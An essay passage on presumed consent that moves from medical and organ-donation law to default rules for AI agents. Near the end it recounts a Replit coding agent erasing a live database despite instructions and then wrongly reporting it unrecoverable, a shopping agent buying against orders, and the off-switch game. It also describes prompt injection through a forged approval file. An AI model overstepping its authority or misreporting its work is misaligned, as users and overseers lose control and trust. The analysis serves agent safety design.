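- the patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to decide, and nobody with legal authority to decide for her is available;
- waiting for consent would put her at risk of death or serious injury;
- a reasonable person would consent, and this patient probably would too.

Comparing the harms of the two possible errors supports the same rule. If letting a willing patient die is nine times as bad as treating an unwilling one, then under the threshold formula, doctors should treat whenever the chance that the patient would agree is above one in ten. For most patients, the chance is far higher.

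Lawyers sometimes say that an unconscious patient has given "implied consent". The court thought it more accurate to say that necessity gives the doctor a privilege to act without consent. That seems right, since the patient has done nothing to communicate consent and the doctor only acts as if she had.

### The card in Georgette Malette's purse

In June 1979, a car carrying Georgette Malette hit a truck in northern Ontario. The crash killed her husband and left her unconscious with severe head injuries. At the hospital, a nurse found a card in her purse that identified her as a Jehovah's Witness. On it, Malette refused blood "under any circumstances" but accepted several substitutes. She had signed the card, but it was not dated or witnessed.

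David Shulman, the doctor on duty, knew about the card. When Malette's blood pressure fell sharply, he gave her transfusions anyway, and he continued after her daughter arrived and objected. Malette recovered and sued. The trial judge found that Shulman had been competent and well-motivated and "may well have" saved her life. But the judge ordered him to pay her $20,000 for battery, which is touching someone without consent or another legal justification. The Ontario Court of Appeal agreed.

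The court said that without the card, Shulman would undoubtedly have been entitled to give the patient blood. The emergency exception assumes that the patient would want treatment, and the card rebutted that assumption. Shulman argued that the patient might have left her religion, signed under pressure from her family, or misunderstood the risks. She might also have changed her mind if a doctor had told her she was about to die. The court found no evidence for any of this, and held that doctors should take the card as a valid statement of her wishes unless there was evidence to the contrary. In effect the card raised a presumption of its own, which the doctor needed evidence to rebut. A letter in the same purse resigning from her congregation might have been enough to let him treat her like any other emergency patient.

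The cost formula by itself would lead to a different decision. If a needless death is nine times as bad as an unwanted transfusion, a doctor who saw a 15% chance that Malette had changed her mind should have given her blood. But a doctor can raise Shulman's doubts about any card, and an unconscious patient can't answer them. If such doubts were enough to justify treatment, nobody could refuse a treatment in advance.

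Shulman also argued that a refusal should not count unless a doctor has explained its risks. The court answered that Malette had written her instructions for a situation in which no doctor could advise her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that a patient's refusal of a bodily intervention often binds doctors even when the patient lacks the information or capacity to give valid consent. It adds that some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood while hoping that doctors will overrule them, because they believe that their religion requires only the refusal. A doctor who transfused such a patient would still violate the patient's right to refuse, even though the patient had hoped for the transfusion.

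Hospitals in Ontario have since written this limit into their rules. At SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, staff may treat without consent in an emergency only if no substitute decision-maker is available or willing to consent and staff know of no wishes the patient expressed while capable and at least sixteen.

### Nancy Cruzan and mistakes that nobody can undo

The reasons for presuming consent weaken as an emergency passes, because doctors have time to ask the people who know the patient. But treatment that has already started usually continues by default. In January 1983 Nancy Cruzan's car overturned in Missouri, and her brain went without oxygen for at least twelve minutes. She survived in a persistent vegetative state, with reflexes but no sign of awareness. Doctors thought a feeding tube could keep her alive for another thirty years, but her parents asked the hospital to remove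 it.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), five of the nine justices held that Missouri could keep Nancy Cruzan's feeding tube in place unless there was clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted it removed. The main evidence was that, about a year before her accident, she had told a housemate she would not want to live unless she could be at least halfway normal. Missouri's highest court had dismissed this as unreliable.

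The majority reasoned that a wrong decision to end treatment "is not susceptible of correction", whereas if a court wrongly continues treatment, new evidence of the patient's wishes may turn up, medicine may advance, or the law may change. Missouri could therefore place more of the risk of error on the people who wanted to stop treatment. If clear and convincing evidence means a probability of about 0.75, the state was treating wrongful withdrawal as three times as bad as wrongful continuation.

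Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that, for the patient, "an erroneous decision in either direction is irrevocable". Removing the tube later can't give back the years she spent in a condition she would have hated, or restore her family's memory of her as she was. He also argued that feeding her was the status quo only because the state had overruled her family. He didn't expect medical advances to help her, because fluid had replaced so much of her brain that she would have needed a brain transplant.

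The risk of an irreversible mistake is a reason to wait only if waiting might bring something useful. A few months after the ruling in Cruzan's case, former colleagues who had known her by her married name came forward with accounts of more conversations, and a Missouri judge found the evidence of her wishes clear and convincing. Doctors removed the feeding tube in December 1990, and she died twelve days later. The majority was right that new evidence might emerge, a possibility Brennan had called "more hypothetical than plausible". But if the judge was right about her wishes, she had spent nearly eight years in a state she never wanted, and, as Brennan had argued, no court could correct that.

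Brennan objected more persuasively to what Missouri would count as evidence. The state demanded strong proof that Cruzan would have refused treatment, but no proof that she would have wanted it. Its court ignored her mother and sister, who were certain she would want to stop treatment, and apparently expected something like a living will, a document refusing treatment in advance. In the surveys Brennan cited, between 9% and 23% of Americans had put such instructions in writing. Most people without a living will have just never got round to writing one, so not having one is weak evidence of what they want. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who voted with the majority, suggested that states might have to respect a patient's choice of someone to decide for her. That would help people who can name a person they trust but can't foresee every illness.

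### Counting mistakes about organ donation

Doctors can't ask a dead person about donating organs, though somebody could have asked while the person was alive. An opt-in law lets doctors remove organs only if the person, or usually the family, has agreed, while an opt-out law lets them do so unless someone has refused.

Gill (2004), in *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation*, argues that opt-out laws respect people's wishes better because they lead to fewer mistakes. American polls give him some support. *Recovery of transplantable organs after cardiac or circulatory death* reports one in which about 69% of people said they were likely to agree to donation. Suppose 100 people die without recording a decision, 70 of them would have agreed, and nobody consults their families. An opt-out law would then lead to 30 mistakes, compared with 70 under an opt-in law.

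| | The 70 who would have agreed | The 30 who would have refused | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opt-in** | 70 missed donations | No mistakes | 70 |
| **Opt-out** | No mistakes | 30 wrongful removals | 30 |

A missed donation is a mistaken restraint, and a wrongful removal is a mistaken action. If the two are equally bad, opt-out is clearly better. If a wrongful removal is *k* times as bad as a missed donation, opt-out does less harm only when

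30*k* < 70

so *k* must be less than about 2.3. Someone who thinks it three times as bad to take organs from an unwilling person as to bury a willing one should prefer opt-in, even though it makes more than twice as many mistakes. The limit depends heavily on public opinion. If 90 of the 100 would have agreed, *k* could be almost 9.

*Organ Donation* (2006), a report by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, questions whether opt-out makes fewer mistakes, since that depends on how many objectors would register. Low registration would probably shrink opt-out's advantage rather than reverse it. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 people favour donation and 280 of them sign up under an opt-in law. The law then misses 420 willing donors, whereas opt-out would cause 300 wrongful removals even if none of the 300 objectors registered. In that case, however, opt-out would be the better rule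 only if a wrongful removal were less than 1.4 times as bad as a missed donor (*k* < 1.4).

When England still had an opt-in law, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2019) pointed out that relatives could and did agree to donation on behalf of people who had never registered. An opt-in law therefore misses far fewer than all 70 willing donors, and consulting relatives under an opt-out law prevents some of the 30 wrongful removals.

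### Whether the two mistakes differ in kind

Robert Veatch and Jonathan Pitt, quoted by the Institute of Medicine, object that taking organs without consent violates a right "not to have his or her body invaded". Failing to take organs from someone who wanted to donate frustrates a wish but violates no right, because nobody has a right to have surgeons take their kidneys. Sunstein reaches a similar view in *Autonomy by Default*. He supports some defaults, such as automatic voter registration, but thinks people should lose certain things only if they explicitly agree. He compares presumed consent to organ donation to a rule that sends 1% of everyone's income to charity unless they object.

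Gill answers that this right belongs to living people who can decide for themselves. MacKay's *Opt-out and consent* sets out Gill's argument. Nobody may touch a competent person's body without permission, but applying that rule to the dead would be absurd, because someone has to do something with a body even if the person left no instructions. Others can only try to treat the body as the person wished. Taking organs from someone who objected and failing to take them from someone who wanted to donate both go against the person's wishes, so Gill considers these mistakes equally bad and recommends whichever law produces fewer of them.

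This answer is too hasty. Someone must bury or cremate a body, but nobody has to open it first. Most people would also mind more if surgeons took their heart against their will than if a hospital failed to take it when they wanted to donate. Gill is right, though, that the difference is smaller after death, when removal causes no pain and disrupts no plans. Probably no one could show that *k* is 2 rather than 3, and the choice of law may depend on which it is.

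MacKay instead replies that the government is choosing how to find out what living people want, as well as what to do with the dead. He imagines a surgeon, Dr Herrera, who knows that his patient Kim may need blood while she is unconscious and that many people in the area are Jehovah's Witnesses. Herrera should obviously ask her before the operation. Assuming that she accepts blood because most patients do would probably be correct, but it would not respect her. MacKay argues that governments should likewise ask people about donation, since governments can afford to ask, the question will arise for some of those people, and many care about the answer. This is a strong argument for asking, but it doesn't settle what to do about people who never reply, and MacKay allows that other considerations might still justify an opt-out law.

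Pierscionek (2008), in *What is presumed when we presume consent?*, objects that actions based on a presumption should be reversible, but removing an organ is not. Brennan's reply to the *Cruzan* majority, that the opposite error is also irreversible, applies here too. The organs become unusable within hours, and a willing donor permanently loses the chance to give them.

The reasoning so far leaves out the patients waiting for transplants. Including them would make a missed donation much worse and strengthen the case for opt-out. It would also strengthen the case for taking organs from people who refused, a practice hardly anyone accepts. Anyone who defends opt-out by counting the recipients therefore needs a separate rule that a known refusal is final, like the rule that protected Malette.

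### What opt-out laws have achieved

Governments adopt opt-out laws mostly in the hope of getting more organs. A well-known experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) suggested that these laws would increase donation. They asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state. When the state treated people as non-donors unless they changed their status, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% who remained donors when that was the default. With no default, 79% chose to donate, so the opt-in default seems to have held people back from a choice most would make if asked. But the choices were hypothetical, and the experiment didn't involve grieving relatives.

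Comparisons between countries give mixed results. Alberto Abadie and Sebastien Gay studied 22 countries over ten years and, after adjusting for other influences, found donation rates 25% to 30% higher under opt-out laws. Adam Arshad and colleagues (2019) compared 35 countries and found 20.3 deceased donors per million people under opt-out and 15.4 under opt-in, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The opt-out countries also had far fewer living donors. Spain, often cited as a success, passed its opt-out law in 1979, but its donation rate rose sharply only after it set up a national network of transplant coordinators a decade later.

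Studies of countries that changed their law are more informative, because they compare each country with its own past. Mattea Dallacker and colleagues (2024) looked at Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales and found no increase in deceased donation after the switch to opt-out laws. However, an earlier review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2020), concluded from experiments, comparisons between countries and studies over time that donation is higher under opt-out laws. It also called the law one factor among many and stressed investment in hospitals.

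Wales switched from opt-in to opt-out organ donation in December 2015. Jane Noyes and colleagues (2019) studied the 205 potential donors from the first eighteen months and found that consent had risen to 61%, from a low of 46% in 2014–15. But consent also rose in the rest of the United Kingdom, where the law had not changed, and Wales had 101 donors in the 21 months after the switch, compared with 104 in the 21 months before. Susanna Madden and colleagues (2020) followed families for longer, from 2016 to 2018, and compared Wales with England, which still had an opt-in law. Overall, 68% of Welsh families and 65% of English families consented. Among families of brain-dead patients, the consent rate gradually became higher in Wales than in England, and the difference was statistically significant after 33 months. Families of patients whose hearts had stopped showed no such change. The Welsh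 law may therefore have had a modest effect that took years to appear.

England followed in May 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, families across the United Kingdom agreed to donation in 68% of cases in 2019–20 and 61% in 2023–24. Nobody can say how much of that fall is due to the law, since the pandemic also disrupted hospitals and may have damaged trust in them. Still, nearly four in ten families refused in 2023–24 despite the new default.

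Families matter so much because doctors rarely remove organs over their objections, even when the law allows it. In Britain, about nine in ten families agree to donation when the patient had registered a decision to donate, but only about half agree when the patient had recorded no decision. Orentlicher describes the resulting dilemma in the United States, where the public would accept presumed consent only in a form that could not end the organ shortage. Some states' cornea laws let officials leave the family out, which dispensed with consent more than it presumed it. The Institute of Medicine reports that after Georgia let medical examiners take corneas without seeking permission, cornea transplants there rose from 25 in 1978 to more than 1,000 in 1984. In a Florida case, an examiner removed tissue while the dead person's family sat in a nearby room.

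An opt-out law can also lose donors. In *When organ donation isn't a donation*, McCartney reports that one in twenty Welsh adults opted out after the law changed, and suspects that some of them would have donated if left to volunteer. One NHS worker surveyed in *I am in favour of organ donation, but I feel you should opt-in* had left the register after many years, furious at the new English law.

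Even a presumed-consent law that increased donation would not end the organ shortage. *Estimated Association Between Organ Availability and Presumed Consent in Solid Organ Transplant*, an American simulation, assumed that presumed consent would increase the number of donors by 5%. In the simulation, the number of people who left the waiting list because they died or became too ill fell by 3% to 10%, depending on how well the extra organs were allocated.

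### What silence shows

Some defenders of opt-out say it doesn't presume consent, because people who stay silent actually consent. If the chair of a meeting announces that silence will count as agreement, a member who says nothing has agreed. The political theorist Ben Saunders applies this reasoning to organ donation, provided that the government has clearly told people what silence means and that opting out is not unreasonably burdensome. His conditions closely resemble Bolinger's publicity and burdens conditions.

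Existing opt-out laws may not meet these conditions. MacKay cites a European survey in which only 28% of people knew their own country's rules on donation. The figure was 19% in Austria, 21% in Spain and 33% in France, all of which have opt-out laws. He imagines Peter, an Austrian who half-noticed a government advertisement and never realised that he had become a donor by doing nothing. Saunders replies that ignorance of the law is no excuse. That may protect the surgeons from a lawsuit, but it doesn't show that Peter agreed to donate, because he didn't know that doing nothing would count as agreeing.

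Silence might still be evidence that Peter was willing, even if it was not consent. On the attitudinal view, which treats consent as a state of mind, people can presume consent when the evidence suggests that the dead person favoured donation. In *Can consent be presumed?* (2011), the philosopher Govert den Hartogh rejects this because he thinks that consent has to be a public act. On his account, existing opt-out laws presume willingness and allow doctors to take organs without consent.

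Silence is stronger evidence of willingness when more objectors know that they need to speak up. Suppose again that 70 people in 100 favour donation and 30 object. Everyone in favour stays silent, and four in five of the objectors who know the rule opt out.

| Objectors who know the rule | Objectors who stay silent | Chance that a silent person is willing | Opt-out does less harm if *k* is below |
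|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 6 | 92% | 11.7 |
| **One in three** | 22 | 76% | 3.2 |
| **One in five** | 25 | 74% | 2.8 |
| **None** | 30 | 70% | 2.3 |

When everyone knows the rule, silence is good evidence, and opt-out is justified even if a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a missed donation. When one objector in five knows it, as the Austrian figure would suggest, silence raises the chance of willingness only from 70% to 74%. Doctors would learn almost as much from an opinion poll. (Objectors may know the rule better than other people do, because they have more reason to find out, in which case the table is too gloomy.)

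Informing people therefore matters more than the choice of default might suggest. Some critics would abolish the default and require everyone to answer yes or no. Saunders (2023), in *Opt-out, mandated choice and informed consent*, replies that a government that can ask everyone could also write to everyone about an opt-out law. He adds that people forced to choose may tick a box as thoughtlessly as they accept website cookies. Both points are fair, but an opt-out law counts everyone who leaves the letter unopened as consenting, while a forced choice would record some careless people as refusing.

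A recorded decision also helps the family. Writing for the BMJ, Rebecca Brown recalled a transplant surgeon who valued being able to show relatives that the patient had signed up to donate. She worried that under an opt-out law, a name on the register would show only that the person had never opted out. Wales and England reduce this problem by letting people register a decision to donate as well as a decision to opt out, so relatives can still learn that the patient chose to donate.

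## Act, refrain or ask: designing defaults for AI agents

An AI agent is software that takes a goal, plans the steps towards it and carries them out using other programs. Unlike a surgeon considering organ donation from someone who has died, an agent can usually ask the people it works for. But every question interrupts somebody, and an agent may take hundreds of steps in an afternoon. Its designers therefore have to decide when it should act on the permission it appears to have, when it should hold back and when it should ask.

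Suppose Dana, a programmer, tells her coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a shared codebase, where people try out changes before merging them into the main version. The agent finds thirty branches that nobody has touched for three months. Most are Dana's, and the main version already includes their changes, so deleting them loses nothing. But one, payments-rewrite, holds unmerged work by her colleague Omar. If the agent deletes it, the work may stay on the server for a while, but it will be hard to find, and the system may eventually erase it.

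### What the default has to settle

"Be careful with other people's work" is too vague for an agent to follow. A usable default has to answer at least five questions.

| Question | A possible answer for Omar's branch |
|---|---|
| **Whose consent does the agent need?** | Omar's, or that of a manager who can decide for him |
| **For which action?** | Deleting the shared copy, but not listing the branch or reading its history |
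| **What triggers the presumption of non-consent?** | The branch contains unmerged work by someone other than Dana |
| **What rebuts it?** | A message from Omar or his manager, sent from their own account, that names the branch |
| **What happens if nobody answers?** | The branch stays, and the agent tells Dana so |

Dana's instruction is good evidence of what she wants done with her own branches, but she can't consent for Omar. Their employer can, since it owns the code. A company policy that unmerged branches expire after ninety days would authorize the deletion in advance, even if Omar disliked it.

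The action matters because "clean up" could mean listing the branches, archiving them or deleting them. OpenAI (2025) used a very similar example in an earlier version of its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI advised working out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and asking about those where appropriate.

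### Adding a third option

The threshold formula compared only acting and holding back. Let p now be the probability that the deletion has all the consent it needs, and measure losses in minutes of people's time. Omar would need 100 minutes to redo his work, so W = 100. A leftover branch wastes about five minutes before someone removes it, so M = 5. Asking a question takes k minutes, including the interruption and the delay. If the answer is reliable, the agent then does the right thing, so asking loses only those k minutes. The agent should ask when k is below both (1 − p)W, the expected loss from deleting, and pM, the expected loss from holding back.

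| Probability of consent | Expected cost of deleting | Expected cost of leaving | Ask if a question costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.952 | 4.76 | 4.76 | 4.76 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 4.95 | 1 |

Even at a 0.9 probability that the agent is allowed to delete the branch, deleting it would lose, on average, more than twice as much time as leaving it. The agent should ask the user if that would take less than 4.5 minutes, and otherwise leave the branch alone. At 0.99, it should ask only if that would take less than one minute, and otherwise delete the branch.

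An answer is worth most when deleting and leaving have the same expected loss, which here happens when p is about 0.952. Even then it saves only 4.76 minutes on average, so a question that takes longer is never worth asking. For shorter questions there are two thresholds. If a question takes one minute, the agent should leave the branch when p is below 0.2, delete it when p is above 0.99, and ask in between.

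Suppose Omar answers only half of the agent's questions, and his silence reveals nothing about what he would have said. If the agent leaves the branch when it gets no reply, asking at p = 0.9 has an expected loss of k + 0.5 × 4.5, or k + 2.25. This is better than leaving the branch without asking as long as k is below 2.25. If the agent deletes the branch when it gets no reply, asking has an expected loss of k + 0.5 × 10, or k + 5. Even if k is zero, this is worse than leaving the branch without asking, which has an expected loss of 4.5.

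*Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture for people who build agents, therefore tells them never to turn "operator unavailable" into implied permission. Agents can face emergencies too, as with the unconscious patient. If Omar's branch exposes a live password to the internet, waiting for him could be the worse mistake, and hiding the branch until he wakes up would be better than deleting it or leaving it visible. The lecture allows for a "break-glass" procedure for emergencies, with stronger identity checks, fuller records and a review afterwards.

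### The off-switch game

A similar result appears in research on whether a robot would let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The action is worth some amount U to the human, and switching off is worth zero. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the model with Nature picking U, which the human knows but the robot does not.

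Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting beats the robot's next best option by the smaller of these two amounts:

E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0)  
E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0)

The first amount is the good the robot would forgo, on average, by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would do by acting at once. If an authorized deletion is worth M and an unauthorized one −W, the two amounts are pM and (1 − p)W, as in the table. For Omar's branch at p = 0.9, waiting is worth 4.5, which is also the most worth giving up for an answer.

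The proof assumes that the robot aims only at what is good for the human, that it is unsure what that is, that the human knows what it is and chooses accordingly, and that waiting has no downside. Because of the last assumption, the robot in the game never does worse by waiting, but Dana's agent sometimes would.

The assumption about the human matters even more. If the human's choice had nothing to do with U, like a coin toss, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who makes mistakes, mostly about small matters, and lets the action go ahead with probability

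1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 50, the human would approve 12% of the deletions that cost 100 minutes and block nearly half of the harmless ones. The value of waiting at p = 0.9 then falls from 4.5 to about 1.2.

A robot that is confident about what to do and doubts the human's judgement may therefore do best by going ahead without asking. Sometimes that is right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the robot defers only because the human's answer is informative. If Dana's agent were certain that payments-rewrite was worthless, the game would give it no reason to heed Omar's refusal. Designers who want a refusal to be binding have to make that a separate rule, as the Ontario court did for Georgette Malette's card.

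### Why refusing access is the safer failure

Computer security has presumed non-consent for much longer. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles. One of them, which they called fail-safe defaults and credited to E. Glaser, is to refuse access unless the system finds a reason to grant it.

They argued that the designers of a large system will overlook something, and the default determines what happens to it. A wrongly refused request tends to come to light quickly, while wrongly granted access can go unnoticed in normal use. Suppose Dana's company gives its agents a list of branches they may delete. If somebody forgets to add an old branch, it stays on the server, and whoever wanted it gone soon notices. Suppose instead that the company lists the branches agents must not delete. If somebody forgets to include payments-rewrite,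 an agent deletes it, and nobody finds out until Omar comes back to it.

In the case of the neighbour's shed, the opposite was true, because needless restraint was the mistake more likely to go unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument works because an authorized person who can't open a file will complain. An agent that silently skips a branch is more like the borrower, since Dana may assume it finished the job. The advantage of a strict default therefore depends on the agent reporting what it left alone and why.

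### What developers' rules presume

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published rules for what their models should do when it is unclear whether an action is permitted, but deployed agents may not follow them.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models grades trust by role. Claude should treat a business that deploys it roughly like a fairly trusted employer, and a user like a fairly trusted adult member of the public. Text in a user's message that is attributed to the business without proof gets only a user's level of trust, unless it is a request to be *more* careful. The asymmetry makes sense because following a false request for caution tends to do less harm. Claude would lose five minutes by obeying a false note in the code to "keep this branch", but might lose 100 minutes by acting on a false "Omar approved this".

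When another AI agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that somebody approved. Claude should check consequential approvals against other information, especially for harmful or irrevocable actions. According to the constitution, pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive step. On long tasks, the constitution also tells Claude to look for ways to ask without stopping work, or to make its choices easy to reverse.

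OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The 2025 version gave no default authority to instructions found in web pages, files or the output of other programs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that this chain of command is fundamentally unchanged.

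The revised Spec lets a model infer unstated wishes from context, but the model should check with people when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection. It should also not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made", a rule that the off-switch game lacked. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) gives a privacy example. A user tells ChatGPT in one conversation that she is pregnant, and later asks it to write to her colleagues about a change of restaurant. The pregnancy may be the reason for the change, but ChatGPT must not mention it, because confiding in the assistant did not give it permission to tell anyone else.

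The revision also lets users explicitly override the rule about controlling side effects, which previously only OpenAI could change. Mowshowitz regrets this, although it may make little practical difference. In the branch example, Dana can switch off the rule even though the side effects of her cleanup fall mostly on Omar, so his protection has to come from the Spec's separate guidance on minimizing harm. A new provision bars models from using delegation to get round a prohibition, so an agent that may not delete a branch may not ask another agent to delete it.

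Microsoft's document is a 37-page draft that should guide models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), and the company has asked for comments on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. In the cost formula, this means that no value of M can justify breaking a rule. The draft therefore gives firmer protection than a calculation would, but it also causes some needless failures.

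OpenAI also has a default about who can agree to something. In January 2026 it began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT, which estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as how long the account has existed and when its owner is active. Those signs are the triggering fact, and the presumed fact is that the user is a minor. Users presumed to be minors get a version with less graphic and sexual material, as do users whose age estimate is uncertain. An adult can rebut the presumption with a selfie or an identity document.

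The default reasonably treats exposing a child to such material as much worse than inconveniencing an adult. But ChatGPT continues to treat an adult as a minor if they don't want to hand over a photograph of their face. Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, tells Claude to adjust if there are signs that a user is a minor, but to avoid assuming so on inconclusive evidence. Anthropic can do this more safely because it requires users of its own app to be adults, though it has to presume that they are, and some teenagers will lie about their age.

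### Old credentials and new instructions

An agent with sensible defaults may still hold credentials that allow far more than anyone has asked of it. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines telling a shopping agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent can buy it anyway, and does, because the shopper gave it access to an account weeks earlier and it still holds a valid token, a piece of data that shops accept as proof of authority. The token is a standing authorization, which covers a type of action until someone withdraws it. The shop never sees the shopper's current instruction not to buy.

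The current instruction should override the token because it is later and more specific, but in practice the token takes precedence unless somebody builds a check. Saltzer and Schroeder warned designers about a version of this problem, advising them to be sceptical of any system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier authority check, because the authority may have changed.

Dana's agent is in the same position if her login lets it delete every branch on the server. In July 2025, as the UT Austin lecture recounts, a coding agent made by Replit erased a live database of records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies, belonging to the business community SaaStr. The agent's instructions repeatedly prohibited changes to the code, but its credentials still worked on the live system. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored.

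Luitel proposes that the company running the agent turn each request into a signed record of its limits, which the user approves and the shop checks before taking payment. In UT Austin's stricter design, each approval covers one exact effect, works once and expires (after fifteen minutes in the lecture's example). The program also checks that nothing has changed just before it acts. If Omar added work to payments-rewrite after his manager approved its deletion, the approval would lapse. A simpler precaution is to give the agent a login that can delete only Dana's branches, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege.

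Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records of the limits a user approved, but it does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds them. In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents acting for users to keep records of their actions. The bill would also direct NIST, the U.S. standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority. Luitel objects that it would not expressly require evidence linking one company's records to another's. NIST's initial project covers agents working inside organisations, so it would help Dana's employer sooner than the shopper.

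The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, offers a partial answer about losses. Rida (2025) explains in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* that under most European civil law, an agent who exceeds their authority generally does not bind the person they act for. Under an exception called apparent authority, that person may have to honour the deal if their own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe the agent had authority. The shopper gave the agent a working token, so the shop has a decent argument that the sale should stand. The shopper could then try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent.

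This resembles Bolinger's account of consent, under which people are also responsible for the misleading signals they send. The shop's argument would be weaker if the shop could easily check the agent's limits. The European Union's digital identity wallets might allow this, since they can carry a verifiable statement such as "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y". A shop that ignored the statement could hardly call its belief reasonable.

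Apparent authority protects outsiders who relied on appearances, but it doesn't give the agent permission to act. An agent that reasons "the server accepts my login, so I may delete this" treats its ability to delete something as evidence that Dana and Omar allow it.

### Too many questions

A strict default can make an agent useless. If Dana has to answer thirty questions at two minutes each, she spends an hour on a job she could have done faster by hand. She may also stop reading the questions. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found in 2013 that people clicked through 70.2% of the Chrome browser's warnings about insecure connections, a figure that Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites in discussing approval prompts. If Dana approves everything without looking, asking has the same results as deleting without asking, plus the burden k of asking.

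One response is to ask better questions. The agent can delete Dana's merged branches without asking and send one message about the rest, listing each branch's owner and date. A more powerful response is to make mistakes easier to undo. Suppose the agent archives payments-rewrite and tells Omar how to restore it in two minutes. W falls from 100 to 2, while p stays at 0.9 because the agent has learned nothing new about Omar's wishes. The expected loss is now 0.2 minutes from acting and still 4.5 from leaving the branch. The agent should therefore act without asking unless a question would take less than 0.2 minutes, or twelve seconds.

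UT Austin's lecture bases its defaults on this idea and sorts them into five grades by how serious and how reversible each effect is. The table applies these grades to Dana's cleanup.

| Effect | Example | Default |
|---|---|---|
| **Observing** | Listing branches and reading their history | Go ahead |
| **Reversible and local** | Deleting Dana's own copy of a merged branch | Go ahead and show what changed |
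| **Reversible and shared** | Archiving Omar's branch | Go ahead and notify people |
| **Consequential for outsiders** | Emailing customers that the payments project is over | A person approves the exact message |
| **Irreversible or destructive** | Wiping the branch and its archived copy | Two people approve, or an emergency procedure applies |

Graded defaults answer most of the objection, but somebody has to assign the grades correctly. An archive that lasts ninety days does not help Omar if he is on leave for six months. Steps that are reversible one at a time may not be reversible together, since an agent can safely delete either a branch or its archived copy, but deleting both loses the work. Some small actions, such as mentioning a pregnancy to colleagues, can never be undone.

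### The same mistake in every repository

A million copies of one model with the same default will mostly interpret "old branches" the same way, whereas a million human assistants would interpret it in many different ways. If the model's interpretation is wrong, most copies will make the same mistake. Anthropic's constitution notes that copies of a model make highly correlated choices and that consistent mistakes compound.

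Repeating the decision a million times doesn't change the threshold, because it multiplies the harms and benefits equally, but the agent may be using the wrong p for a whole group of people. Suppose that 900,000 requests come from people who work alone, for whom deletion is fine 99.9% of the time, and 100,000 come from teams, for whom it is fine 90% of the time. The average is about 98.9%. If a question takes two minutes, an agent that knows only the average will delete without asking and wrongly delete 10,900 branches, 10,000 of them belonging to teams. As in the village with the broken gate latches, one group bears nearly all the mistakes.

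If the agent first checks whether anyone else has worked on the branch, it can ask teams without interrupting people who work alone. If the answers are reliable, wrongful deletions fall to 900, and the total time lost falls from 1,090,000 minutes to 290,000. A shared default is also easier to correct than a million assistants, because its developer can change every copy once the pattern shows up. Saltzer and Schroeder would add that users should be able to replace a shared mechanism that doesn't suit them. A company with many half-finished experiments could then set a stricter rule about branches without waiting for the developer.

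### Forged approvals

The evidence that rebuts a presumption of non-consent can also be fake. Someone trying to sabotage the payments project could add a file to the code that says "Omar has approved the deletion of all old branches", and the agent would read it while doing its job. Engineers call this prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it in the hope that the model will obey it.

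By Bayes' theorem, such a file should count for little. Suppose the agent starts from even odds that Omar consents, and that the file turns up in 10% of cases where he does and 5% of cases where he doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so finding the file raises the probability of consent only from 0.5 to 0.67. If a digitally signed approval turns up in 10% of cases where he consents but only 0.01% of cases where he doesn't, the ratio is 1,000 and the probability rises to 0.999. An agent is therefore much harder to fool if its default can be rebutted only from the right account than if any text with the right wording is enough.

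Attackers can fake silence too. If the agent deletes a branch when Omar hasn't objected within a day, an attacker only has to keep the question from reaching him. An attacker can also forge a refusal. That is usually harmless when the agent is tidying up, but not when it is trying to shut an intruder out of a hospital's network.

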